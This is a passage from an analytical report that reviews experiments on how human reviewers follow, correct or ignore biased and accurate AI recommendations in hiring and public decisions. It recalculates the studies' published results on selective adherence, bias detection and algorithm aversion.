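Ignoring the AI still limits the damage. In the example, women end up with an impact ratio of 48.8 ÷ 51.2 = 0.95, whereas the AI alone would have chosen no women. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first conclusion, but it also suggests that these reviewers discriminated less than the generic AI would have alone, because they gave its grades so little weight.

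### Did people follow the AI when it agreed with them?

The results for nationality suggest that participants may have corrected for the AI's preference for men. The generic AI gave nationality less weight than gender, yet its nationality grades had the clearer effect, and Italian applicants fared worse. One explanation is that participants already slightly favoured Germans, so the AI's nationality grades matched their preference, whereas its gender grades went against their preference for women. The fair AI didn't remove German participants' bias against Italians.

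Selective adherence would produce this pattern. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs. But people can agree with an AI more often without being more influenced by it. Suppose one person would choose the man in 55% of pairs when alone, and another in 40%. A biased AI raises both figures by 5 points, to 60% and 45%. The first person agrees with the AI more often than the second, but it has influenced both equally.

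One can separate the two by checking whether the AI strengthens the link between people's stated preferences and their choices. If people who prefer men follow a pro-male AI and people who prefer women ignore it, the gap between the two groups' choices should widen. On a graph of choices against stated preferences, the line would be steeper with the generic AI than with no AI.

The researchers drew these lines to test a related worry, that even a fair AI could help a prejudiced employer discriminate more precisely. In their example, a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the employer hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. An accurate AI shows that her lead is only 1 point, so the man gets the job. Without AI, the employer has to guess, and he may hire her because he overestimates her at 8 and underestimates him at 5. If AI often prevented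 hires like hers, the lines would be steeper with either AI than without one.

Participants who said they preferred women chose more women, and those who said they preferred Italians chose more Italians. The lines were mostly parallel, so these preferences mattered about as much with an AI as without one. The fair AI made personal bias neither more precise nor weaker. The parallel lines are also evidence against selective adherence, since the generic AI seems to have moved people by similar amounts whatever their stated preferences.

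Comparisons between groups of participants are less clear. The generic AI shifted men's choices towards male applicants more than women's, which fits selective adherence. On nationality, the full report is inconsistent. Gaudeul and colleagues write in one passage that the shift against Italians was larger among Italian participants, and in another that the AI influenced Germans more than Italians to favour Germans. HR participants' stated preferences also did not predict their gender choices well, so a test that relies on stated preferences may miss some selective adherence. The study therefore leaves open whether people chose which advice to follow.

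### Was it algorithm aversion?

Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion, because participants ignored advice that would have earned them more. The table compares the applicants that participants chose with those the AI recommended.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR: sums solved by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| HR: sums solved by recommended applicants | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
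| Banking: points repaid by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Banking: points repaid by recommended applicants | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Access to an AI did not improve people's choices. HR participants without AI did no better than chance, and those with AI did about the same. Most participants in both professions would have done best by following the AI every time.

The possible gain was small, though. An HR participant who always followed the generic AI would have hired someone who solved about 5 more sums, worth 20 points or roughly 85 cents. With the fair AI, the gain was about 22 cents. The AI's advantage may also be exaggerated, because it was grading people whose results had helped to train it. With so little money at stake, participants had little reason to study the grades closely, and they had no way to learn from experience that the AI was better at the task than they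 were.

The experiment also did not include advice from a human expert, so it can't show whether people distrusted the AI because it was a machine or would have ignored anyone's advice.

Some people who used the generic AI may have seen the −− beside a woman's gender and rejected the advice on principle. But others ignored the fair AI just as often, even though they had learned that relying on it would not lead them to discriminate by gender or nationality. If many people had rejected the generic AI out of concern for fairness, participants should have followed it less often than the fair one.

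The results suggest that employers who replace a discriminatory tool with a fairer one may see less improvement than expected if reviewers pay little attention to either. The fair AI's advice could have reduced the effect of people's own biases, but only when they accepted it.

### What did participants say about their choices?

According to the European Commission's project page, the study aimed partly to find out whether people use AI to discriminate deliberately, or discriminate because they trust it too much or too little. The researchers therefore interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who repeated part of the task while thinking aloud and then discussed how the AI had reached its recommendation.

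Many of the professionals put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. One German banking professional said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said that whether to favour applicants with certain characteristics depended on company policy. Some were willing to accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. Most did not know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI.

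A reviewer may notice that a tool marks women down and still think it isn't her job to object. An employer who wants her to correct the tool would have to tell her so. Participants did ask for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

They also thought they could judge individual cases better than an AI, especially qualities that come across in conversation. In a follow-up workshop, Italian HR professionals stressed how much a real interview matters to them, whereas the experiment had reduced it to a single score. They wanted finer grades, for example from 0 to 100, and reasons for each grade. Banking professionals emphasised feedback more, because they would trust an AI more after seeing its recommendations turn out well.

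These comments offer plausible reasons for the low rate of compliance, but they can't establish why 1,411 people chose as they did. They came from a small, self-selected group of thirteen volunteers, who were reflecting on the task some time after doing it. Such accounts may also be unreliable, because participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its recommendations than those who said they hadn't. No employer was giving instructions during the experiment, so loyalty to a company could have affected choices only as a habit that people brought from work.

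### Do other experiments on gender agree?

The result may depend on the type of AI. Peng and colleagues found in 2022 that people reduced the bias of some types of model and repeated the bias of others. The Commission study can't test this, because all four of its models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees. Its fair and generic versions used different information, but participants saw both versions' grades in the same format.

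In *Hiring in the Digital Society*, a University of Amsterdam dissertation, Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir (2026) studied AI recommendations together with gender-stereotyped wording in job advertisements and candidate profiles. The recommendations influenced how people rated the candidates' fit for the job. They did not fully determine whom people selected, which is broadly in line with the Commission study.

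The Commission study recorded only which of two applicants each person picked, so it could have missed an influence that ratings could show. Suppose a reviewer would rate a woman 8 out of 10 and a man 6, but rates the man 7 because the AI recommends him. The reviewer still picks the woman, so the choice doesn't show the AI's effect. Such changes could still matter to an employer who adds up ratings from several reviewers or stages, because a candidate who gains a point each time may eventually overtake someone whom every reviewer preferred at first.

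## Do people notice the bias, and do they undo it?

In the Aachen study, participants could edit the scores that an AI had given to job applicants. When the AI marked Turkish applicants down, participants undid a little under half of the penalty on average, but about 60% of them did not report a bias when the researchers asked. The study gives only weak evidence of selective adherence, which means following a biased recommendation when one shares the bias. The best-known evidence for it comes from Dutch experiments, where the pattern appeared among ordinary citizens and reversed among civil servants.

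### What could participants change?

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) report an online experiment they ran from RWTH Aachen University with 260 German speakers. The participants' average age was 31, and 46% were students. Most (78.5%) had no experience in human resources, and 61% had never taken part in hiring anyone.

The researchers invited participants to test an algorithm that screened applicants for two jobs, one managing AI projects and one developing software. For each job, participants saw eight men, each with a photo, name, age, degrees and previous positions. A slider beside each man showed his score from 0 to 100, which participants could change. They then saw a message that the software was calculating a final selection, and three seconds later two finalists appeared. The researchers had chosen these finalists in advance, so changing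 the scores had no effect on the selection. Participants could say they were satisfied, or pick one of nine factors they would have given more weight, such as previous experience or a mix of backgrounds.

Five of the eight men had German names, two had Turkish names and one had neither. They formed four matched pairs, and the differences within a pair could be as small as a job title written in German for one man and in English for the other. Two pairs matched a German applicant with a Turkish one. Half the participants saw a fair AI, which scored the men in each pair within 2% of each other. The other half saw a biased AI, which scored each Turkish applicant 10% below his German match and never chose a Turkish finalist.

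### How much of the penalty did they take back?

Participants edited the scores a good deal even when they were fair, but those who saw the biased scores edited more. They moved each man's score up or down by an average of 11.82 points, compared with 9.45 points in the fair group. The difference was statistically significant but small. The type of AI accounted for about 1.6% of the variation in editing that the other factors left unexplained (partial η² = .016).

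Participants can edit a biased AI's recommendations more without correcting more of the bias. In the manager round, people with the biased AI lowered one German applicant's score by 14 points, compared with 8 in the fair group, although his match was also German and the bias had affected neither of them. Testing whether participants undid the penalty requires comparing the two applicants within each German–Turkish pair.

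The most extreme edits show the size of the penalty in slider points. The largest cut to the first German applicant was 89 points and the largest rise was 11, so he must have started at about 89. The same reasoning puts the matched Turkish applicant at 80. A 10% penalty was therefore about 9 or 10 points.

In that pair, for the manager job, the group that saw biased recommendations lowered the German applicant's score by 6.42 points and raised the Turkish applicant's by 4.72, a relative shift of 11.14 points. The group that saw fair recommendations also shifted the pair by 4.50 points in the Turkish applicant's favour, although there was no penalty to undo. The difference of 6.64 points is the part of the shift that the bias prompted. The table gives the same calculation for all four pairs. These are this report's own calculations from the published averages, as Rosenthal-von der Pütten and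 Sach did not report this measure.

| Pair | Shift towards the Turkish applicant, biased AI | Same shift, fair AI | Penalty taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, first pair | 11.14 | 4.50 | 6.64 |
| Manager, second pair | 4.08 | 0.53 | 3.55 |
| Software developer, first pair | 6.52 | 1.88 | 4.64 |
| Software developer, second pair | 1.73 | −0.32 | 2.05 |
| Average | 5.87 | 1.65 | 4.22 |

Participants undid about 4 points of the AI's 10-point penalty against Turkish applicants, or 42% (47% if the penalty was 9 points). The rest remained in their scores. Slightly more than half of the correction, and all of it in the second software pair, came from marking the German applicants down rather than marking the Turkish ones up.

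These figures are rough. Assuming the individual corrections are independent, the average has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, and the result for the second software pair could easily be chance. Averages also don't show how many people corrected the scores. The average would be the same if 42% of participants had removed the whole penalty and the rest had left it alone.

It is also unclear which comparison matters most to an applicant. In the first manager pair, the biased group edited the scores enough to put the Turkish applicant slightly ahead of his German match. But he would have been further ahead if the AI had been fair, and his lower score could count against him when an employer compares him with the other six men. The fair group may have favoured Turkish applicants out of goodwill, or because of small differences in the starting scores or the profiles. No group scored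 the men unaided, so we cannot tell which.

### Who reported the bias?

At the end, the researchers asked everyone whether the algorithm's decisions had been biased in favour of German applicants. In the biased group, 54 of 130 people said yes and 76 (58%) said no. In the fair group, 15 of 130 said yes, although the AI had treated matched men alike.

Those 15 people suggest that some of the 54 were guessing or giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. If 11.5% of people would say yes whatever they had seen, the share who really detected the bias was about 34%:

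(0.415 − 0.115) ÷ (1 − 0.115) ≈ 0.34

The question also made the bias easier to detect by naming the group to think about. A reviewer at work would have to suspect bias without that prompt. But Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach think more participants might have reported bias if the question had asked about bias "against" Turkish applicants instead of bias in favour of Germans.

Participants were somewhat less satisfied with the biased AI's finalists, rejecting 60% of its selections compared with 50% of the fair AI's. But when they gave a reason, it was seldom about ethnicity. Across both groups, participants were dissatisfied 286 times. In 101 of these cases they wanted more applicants with a lot of experience, and in 44 they wanted more applicants from different backgrounds. They could choose only one reason, so some who chose experience may also have had applicants' backgrounds in mind.

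People who missed the bias rated the AI's fairness at 3.80 out of 5, about the same as the 3.67 given to the fair AI, while those who reported the bias rated it at 2.44. The comparison with the fair AI slightly favours the biased one, because it leaves out the biased AI's harshest critics. People who reported the bias also had a lower opinion of algorithms in general. Perhaps the experience lowered their opinion, or perhaps sceptics are better at spotting bias. General attitudes to algorithms did not differ between the whole group given the biased AI and the group given the fair one, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

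### Why can people correct a score without seeing the pattern?

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach expected people who edited more to notice the bias more often, but found no such link in either round. They write in their abstract that reduced reliance on the algorithm led to more noticing, but only dissatisfaction with the finalists was linked to noticing. For the software job, 55% of dissatisfied participants in the biased group reported the bias, compared with 25% of satisfied ones. It is unclear which came first, since participants may have been dissatisfied because they had already noticed the bias.

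The test was also imprecise because it used the total amount of editing. A participant who reordered all the applicants by age would count as a heavy editor, while one who raised only the two Turkish applicants, by 10 points each, would count as a light one. A test based on corrections within pairs might have found a link.

Still, reviewers could undo the bias without noticing it, because correcting a score only requires comparing it with the candidate's record. Suppose a reviewer sees a former deputy chief executive with a score of 80, thinks that's too low, and raises it to 88. She has removed most of his penalty and may never have considered his name. To recognise discrimination, she would have to remember how the AI scored similar men and see that those with Turkish names always got lower scores.

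The difference matters because correcting a score helps only one applicant. A reviewer who raises a score without noticing the bias cannot report it to her employer, so the software will go on penalising Turkish applicants whose files she reads less carefully or never opens.

The bias was hard for participants to see from the finalists alone. Two names drawn at random from eight men, two of them Turkish, would include no Turkish finalist 54% of the time, and this would happen for both jobs 29% of the time. An all-German list was therefore weak evidence of bias unless a participant also checked who was left out and how qualified they were.

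Older research on pay suggests that how evidence is presented affects whether people recognise discrimination. Opotow (1992), in *Affirmative Action and Social Justice*, summarises an experiment by Diana Cordova, who showed people salary data either one case at a time or in aggregate. Both groups could see that women earned less, but only those who saw the aggregate data attributed the gap to sex discrimination. Recruiters normally meet applicants one at a time, as did the participants in Aachen.

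Some kinds of unfairness are also easier to see than others. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, researchers showed people the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments of an imaginary company. People easily detected discrimination when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They found it harder to detect when the better-qualified sex earned more, but not by as much as it should have. An AI that takes a few points off every member of a group can do much of its harm in this second way, because a strong applicant from that group may still rank above weak applicants and lose only to equally qualified people from other groups.

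People seem to notice an AI's bias mainly when it makes visible mistakes. Chen, Jang and Sundar tested this outside hiring in *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025), using three experiments with 769 people and a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. In one version, the happy training faces were white and the sad ones were Black. Most participants did not notice anything wrong. They perceived bias mainly when the system then misread the faces of one race more than the other. People rarely get that cue from a hiring tool, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

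People's race or ethnicity may also affect whether they notice bias. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that Black participants were more likely than white ones to suspect a problem, especially when the sad faces were all Black. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach did not compare participants by ethnic background, so their study can't show whether people of Turkish descent would have noticed more of the bias.

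### Do people let a bias stand when they share it?

If participants in Aachen showed selective adherence, those with negative views of Turkish people should have left the penalties in place. The researchers measured these views with three questionnaires and compared each with the amount of editing in the manager and software rounds. Only one of the six tests was significant. People who reported more sympathy and similar feelings towards Turkish people edited more in the manager round, with a correlation of 0.156 in size.

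That is weak evidence. If views had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time. The amount of editing includes changes to all applicants, including the German ones. The reported p-value is also consistent with a sample of all 260 participants, half of whom received no biased advice. The published correlation is negative, so it supports the researchers' interpretation only if lower numbers on the scale meant warmer feelings. They probably did, because the answers ran from "very often" to "never", but the paper does not say so.

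Participants' attitudes were a slightly better predictor of who reported the bias. One questionnaire included statements such as "Turkish People should not push themselves where they are not wanted", and people who agreed more with these were less likely to say that the AI had favoured Germans. In the researchers' model, each additional point on this five-point scale halved the odds of reporting a bias. Perhaps these participants paid less attention to the Turkish applicants, or noticed their lower scores and thought them deserved.

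The model does little to predict who will miss a bias, though. It explained 5% of the variation and classified 73.5% of participants correctly. Guessing "no" for everybody would have been just as accurate, since 191 of the 260 participants reported no bias. These figures again seem to include the fair group, in which "no" was the correct answer.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach report evidence of selective adherence. Their data are compatible with it, but chance could also reasonably explain the result. Evidence from the Commission study is also mixed, since people's stated preferences mattered about as much with an AI as without one.

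### What did the Dutch experiments find?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) introduced this way of testing selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Volunteers without special training do sit on such boards, so the task was less artificial for ordinary citizens than most hiring experiments.

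Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher from a personnel officer, which was positive, mixed or negative. They also saw a score of 4, 6 or 8 out of 10 for the teacher's future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

The teacher with the lowest score was never the one with the negative evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted a participant as following the score if they let the lowest-scored teacher go.

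In the first study, with 605 citizens, only 11.5% followed the algorithm's recommendation and 11.9% followed the consultants'. Most people let go of the teacher with the poor written evaluation. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, which they define as following an algorithm more than an equally qualified human.

The second study, with 904 citizens, varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. For some participants she had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis of the names included only participants of Dutch descent. The third study repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The table shows how often people let the lowest-scored teacher go.

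| Participants and source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, human consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens, both sources | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, human consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both sources | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name (12.3%, compared with 8.6% otherwise). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as selective adherence. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test (p = .042), which ignores differences in the opposite direction to the one predicted. That test is legitimate because they registered the prediction beforehand, but a two-sided test gives p = .083.

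Nearly all of the difference came from people who thought that humans had produced the score. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point (22 of 189 people against 23 of 216). The researchers argue that the bias occurs with both kinds of advice because the two gaps did not differ significantly. That argument is reasonable but limited, because the groups were small. The evidence on whether people follow an algorithm selectively is the one-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

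Another weakness of the design is that El Amrani always had the lowest score, so participants who let her go may have acted on her name and ignored the score. That would be ordinary discrimination, which would have happened without any advice. To separate it from the effect of the scores, the researchers would have needed a version in which El Amrani had a good score, or one with no scores.

### Why did the civil servants differ?

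The civil servants took part in February 2021, just after a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used an algorithm to flag benefit claims for checking, with nationality as one of its inputs. Officials reviewed the flagged claims by hand throughout, but they still wrongly accused many families, often from ethnic minorities, of fraud and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

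Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination, which is plausible. A third of them mentioned the scandal when giving an example of how public bodies use algorithms. They also followed the algorithm less than they followed the human consultants, by 4.8% to 8.6%. This difference was smaller and not statistically significant among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms.

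This last comparison helps explain why civil servants distrusted the algorithm, but it doesn't directly explain why they treated El Amrani more leniently, since they did so by about the same amount when the score came from humans. Civil servants may have more practice at treating people equally, or they may have wanted to appear fair in a survey run by a panel with links to the government. The task had also changed slightly, because the lowest-scored teacher now always had the best written evaluation, which made it harder to justify letting her go. Nobody had tested civil servants before the scandal, so the data can't show whether it made them more lenient. If awareness was the cause, training reviewers to look for bias might work too, although a course is a much weaker stimulus than a scandal that brought down the government.

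There are signs of selective adherence in real decisions by American judges. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite research by Megan Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who used a risk score to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cites a later study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. But these defendants were not matched, so the judges may have been responding to other differences between the cases.

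## When do people lean on the AI instead of their own judgement?

People followed the AI far more in some of these experiments than in others. They acted as if they had accepted its advice in about 81% of decisions in the Washington study, but only about 10% in the Commission study. Other experiments have varied the AI's quality, the source of the advice or what people know about their own performance. They suggest that recruiters follow an AI more when they hear it is accurate, and that people hand decisions over more readily after learning how often they are right themselves. Time pressure and a weak sense of responsibility are popular explanations, but much less evidence supports them.

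### How much weight does it take to pass on a bias?

A simple model helps here, though it is only an illustration and nobody's decisions follow it exactly. Suppose a reviewer scores candidates out of 100 and combines her score with the AI's. She gives the AI's score a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w. Her scores are accurate, and so are the AI's, except that the AI takes b points off one candidate. If that candidate is really d points better than his rival, his lead in the combined scores is:

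(1 − w) × d + w × (d − b) = d − w × b

He therefore loses whenever his true advantage is smaller than w × b. If the AI marks him down by 10 points, a reviewer who weights both scores equally (w = 0.5) will pass him over when his advantage is under 5 points. A reviewer who gives the AI a weight of only 0.1 will still pass him over when his advantage is under 1 point. If the two candidates are tied, as they nearly were in the Washington study, any positive weight on the AI's score decides the choice. Participants in the Aachen study reversed about 42% of the penalty, as if they gave the AI's scores a weight of about 0.58.

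An algorithm from another experiment shows how much the closeness of the candidates matters. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (2022), Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler had 744 online workers solve visual puzzles, count zeros in grids, and then do a "job" of 12 exercises that mixed the two. Their algorithm predicted each worker's job score from the earlier results:

job score = 0.33 × puzzles solved + 0.39 × grids counted + 2.6, minus 0.34 if the worker is a man

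The deduction for men reflected a real pattern, because women did slightly better at the job than men with the same earlier results. The deduction was small, about a third of one exercise, but it could outweigh an extra puzzle. If a man solved one more puzzle than a woman and counted as many grids, he gained 0.33 for the puzzle and lost 0.34 for being a man, so the algorithm picked the woman. When the researchers simulated random pairs of workers, 53.1% of the algorithm's hires were women. In the pairs used for the experiment, where the two workers had similar results, 84.9% of its hires were women, although a woman was the better performer in only 62.6% of pairs.

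### Can a reviewer act sensibly and still pass on a bias?

A reviewer can have good reason to rely on a biased AI if she doesn't know about the bias. Suppose her scores and the AI's are each typically off by 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the two cancels some of the errors and leaves a typical error of about 7 points. If she believes the AI is fair, her best choice is then to weight the two scores equally.

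If the AI also takes 10 points off every woman's score, the reviewer's combined scores for women will be 5 points too low on average. The typical error in those scores rises to √(7.1² + 5²), or about 8.7 points, which is still less than the 10 points she would have missed by on her own. She is more accurate with the AI, even about the women it treats unfairly, so checking her overall accuracy would give her no reason to distrust it. But the AI's bias lowers every woman's score, whereas her own errors would have raised women's scores about as often as they lowered them.

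A reviewer can pass on more of the bias when the AI is otherwise more accurate. If the AI's typical error, apart from the bias, were 5 points instead of 10, the best weight for its scores would be 0.8, and the reviewer would pass on 8 points of the penalty instead of 5. A reviewer who knew about the bias would do best to add the 10 points back and keep the weight the same. If she instead gave all the AI's scores less weight, she would remove only part of the penalty and lose good information about every candidate.

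### Do people check less when the AI is better?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how closely a reviewer chooses to read each candidate's file. In the model, a careful look always reveals the right answer but takes effort, so the reviewer takes one only when the risk of a mistake is large enough. Suppose she checks only when that risk is above 10%. If the AI leaves her 80% sure about a candidate, she checks and gets it right. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, she accepts its advice and is wrong one time in 20. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though she acts reasonably in both cases.

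To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so every decision had a right answer. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three tools, and told them how accurate their tool was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. The table shows his estimates for the other 32, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

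| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds spent on each application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters followed the AI more when they had heard it was better. They also spent about 11 seconds less on each application with the 85% tool than with the 75% tool, but about as long as recruiters who had no AI. These timings suggest that the mediocre AI made recruiters more careful, rather than that the good one made them less attentive, as the title implies. How often they clicked to reveal more of an application did not differ significantly between the two tools.

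The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua also used a 10-point scale that gave recruiters more credit for being confident when they were right. On that scale, the group with the 75% tool scored about 0.2 points higher, just short of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

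The agreement rates need some care too. A recruiter who ignored the 75% tool, and was right 72% of the time on her own, would still agree with it in about 61% of decisions if their mistakes were unrelated:

0.72 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.25 ≈ 0.61

The recruiters agreed with the AI in only 53% of cases. Perhaps they tended to reject its recommendations because they had heard it was mediocre. But that should have lowered their accuracy unless they were remarkably good at spotting its mistakes, so this figure is hard to interpret.

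In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Collins draws the opposite lesson from the same data. Recruiters with the 85% tool were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. Recruiters with the perfect AI overruled it about 15% of the time, even though they had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases. Dell'Acqua's model implies that distrust of an AI can only improve decisions, because it assumes that distrustful reviewers check more and that checking always finds the right answer. But his recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so overruling a good tool was usually a mistake.

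Collins also notes that the instructions for the two tools differed in more than the percentage. They said the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a tool's accuracy from the effect of praise. If praise alone can make reviewers less careful, a vendor's sales pitch could do so whether or not the product deserved it, but nobody has tested that here.

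Dell'Acqua found that the 75% tool raised accuracy by 3.1 points among participants who reported considerable recruiting experience, and by 0.4 points among the rest. He concludes that experienced recruiters drove the tool's benefit, but a gap of that size between two small groups could easily be due to chance.

None of these tools was designed to favour a group, so the link to discrimination is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a reviewer who accepts more of an AI's advice will also accept more of any bias in it.

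### Do people follow bad advice more when it comes from an algorithm?

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) tested this with 694 French professionals who took part in hiring at their companies. Each read an advertisement for a human resources manager and two short résumés, one that matched the job exactly and one that was clearly weaker. Some saw no recommendation, while others saw one for either the stronger or the weaker candidate, from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm made by a fictional start-up.

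| Recommendation | Recruiters who ranked the weaker candidate first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Human expert recommends the weaker candidate | 40.0% |
| Algorithm recommends the weaker candidate | 55.4% |

Bad advice from the algorithm led most recruiters to choose the wrong candidate, while the same advice from the expert had little effect. Yet recruiters rated their trust in the expert about 0.4 points higher on a 9-point scale. As in the Washington study, people's opinion of the advice did not reliably predict how much it influenced them.

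The weighting model explains part of this result. Without advice, recruiters rated the stronger candidate only about half a point higher on a 10-point scale, so bad advice had only a small lead to overturn. When the algorithm recommended the weaker candidate, it shifted the ratings by about three-quarters of a point. But the model also predicts that good advice should widen the lead by a similar amount, and it widened the lead by less than a tenth of a point, indistinguishable from zero. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that recruiters may have thought the algorithm had spotted something they had missed. That could explain why recruiters gave in when it disagreed with them, but the researchers did not test this.

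The researchers looked for traits that predicted who would follow the algorithm's bad advice. Recruiters with more expertise in recruitment tended to follow it more, as did those who believed they were superior to the algorithm, while more conscientious recruiters tended to follow it less. These results are exploratory and odd in places. The text describes an analysis of the 156 recruiters who received the bad advice, but the results table lists 287, the number who received any advice from the algorithm.

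A larger set of experiments found no comparable difference between human and machine advice. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) had people check 16 two-page résumés against a list of requirements. Half of the candidates met the requirements, and three-quarters of the advice was correct. In the first two experiments, some participants read that the advice came from a new colleague and others that it came from recruiting software. Among 370 students, those told the advice came from a colleague did slightly better, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for attitudes and experience. Among 242 human resources employees, the stated source made no significant difference.

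Incorrect advice led to worse decisions in both groups. The employees were right 68.2% of the time with no advice, 71.4% with correct advice and 55.9% with incorrect advice. People who followed a wrong recommendation rated its quality about as highly as those who followed a correct one, so they probably hadn't noticed the mistake.

It is unclear why the two studies disagree about the source. Participants in Cecil's experiments had a checklist and two practice résumés with feedback, whereas the French recruiters had to compare two candidates as a whole. A checklist may give people something firmer to rely on than the adviser's reputation. The human adviser was also a new colleague in one study and the head of an agency the company had used before in the other. Neither study varied these details.

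The results can be put on the same scale as the earlier ones. If people accept wrong advice without thinking in a share c of decisions, and otherwise choose as they would alone, then for the employees in Cecil's experiment:

(1 − c) × 68.2% = 55.9%, so c ≈ 0.18

The same calculation gives about 31% for the French recruiters who received bad advice from the algorithm. Both figures lie between those for the Commission and Washington studies. The high figure in Washington fits the model, because the candidates there were nearly tied. But the studies also differed in their participants, pay and way of presenting the advice. None of them varied the gap between candidates while keeping everything else the same, so the closeness of the candidates is a plausible but untested explanation.

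The difficulty of the decision may also matter. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers report that recruiters at Jobindex decide for each job whether to consult the AI's list, often based on how difficult the job seems and its industry.

### Are people too confident to hand the decision over?

Dargnies and colleagues studied this with their algorithm in a second part of the experiment. They recruited 754 people from the US on Prolific to play managers. Each manager saw the full results of 20 workers, to learn how the early tasks related to the job, and then chose one worker from each of 20 pairs. A manager earned £2 if one randomly selected choice was correct. Afterwards, managers estimated how many choices they had got right and decided whether to let the algorithm's choices replace their own.

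In one experiment, 34.1% of managers handed the choice of worker over to an algorithm, although it picked the better worker 66.9% of the time and managers did so only 55.9% of the time. Keeping control cost the average manager about 22 pence. When the researchers first told managers how many choices they had got right, and whether they had over- or underestimated themselves, 49.8% handed over the choice. When the researchers showed them the algorithm's formula instead, 32.2% did, which was not a significant change.

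The researchers assigned the feedback at random, so the feedback itself made people more willing to use the algorithm. Dargnies and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The more managers overestimated themselves, the less likely they were to hand the decision to the algorithm without feedback, and the more feedback changed their decisions. But the average overestimate was tiny, since managers thought they had got 11.5 of the 20 pairs right and actually got 11.2. It was statistically significant only among men, who guessed 11.7 and got 11.0.

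Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because in the researchers' statistical model, feedback raised the share who handed the decision to the algorithm by about 13 percentage points even among managers who had estimated their score exactly right. Perhaps a vague sense of having done only slightly better than chance is easier to ignore than an official score that confirms it. Managers may also have underestimated the algorithm, but the researchers didn't ask them to estimate its accuracy, so their data can't be used to measure how much this mattered.

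Letting the algorithm choose would have made hiring more accurate, but managers would have ended up with far fewer men. Women were the better choice 62.6% of the time. The managers hired them 56.1% of the time, and the algorithm hired them 84.9% of the time.

The managers had to decide whether to give up control of all 20 choices, and they had not seen whom the algorithm would pick. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's recruiters kept control and saw a specific recommendation beside the candidates, which they followed despite having reason to doubt the algorithm. The two results are compatible, because people can refuse to let an algorithm decide for them and still let its advice influence them. Human review is more like the recruiters' situation, so reviewers' reluctance to be replaced by software is little reason to expect them to resist its recommendations.

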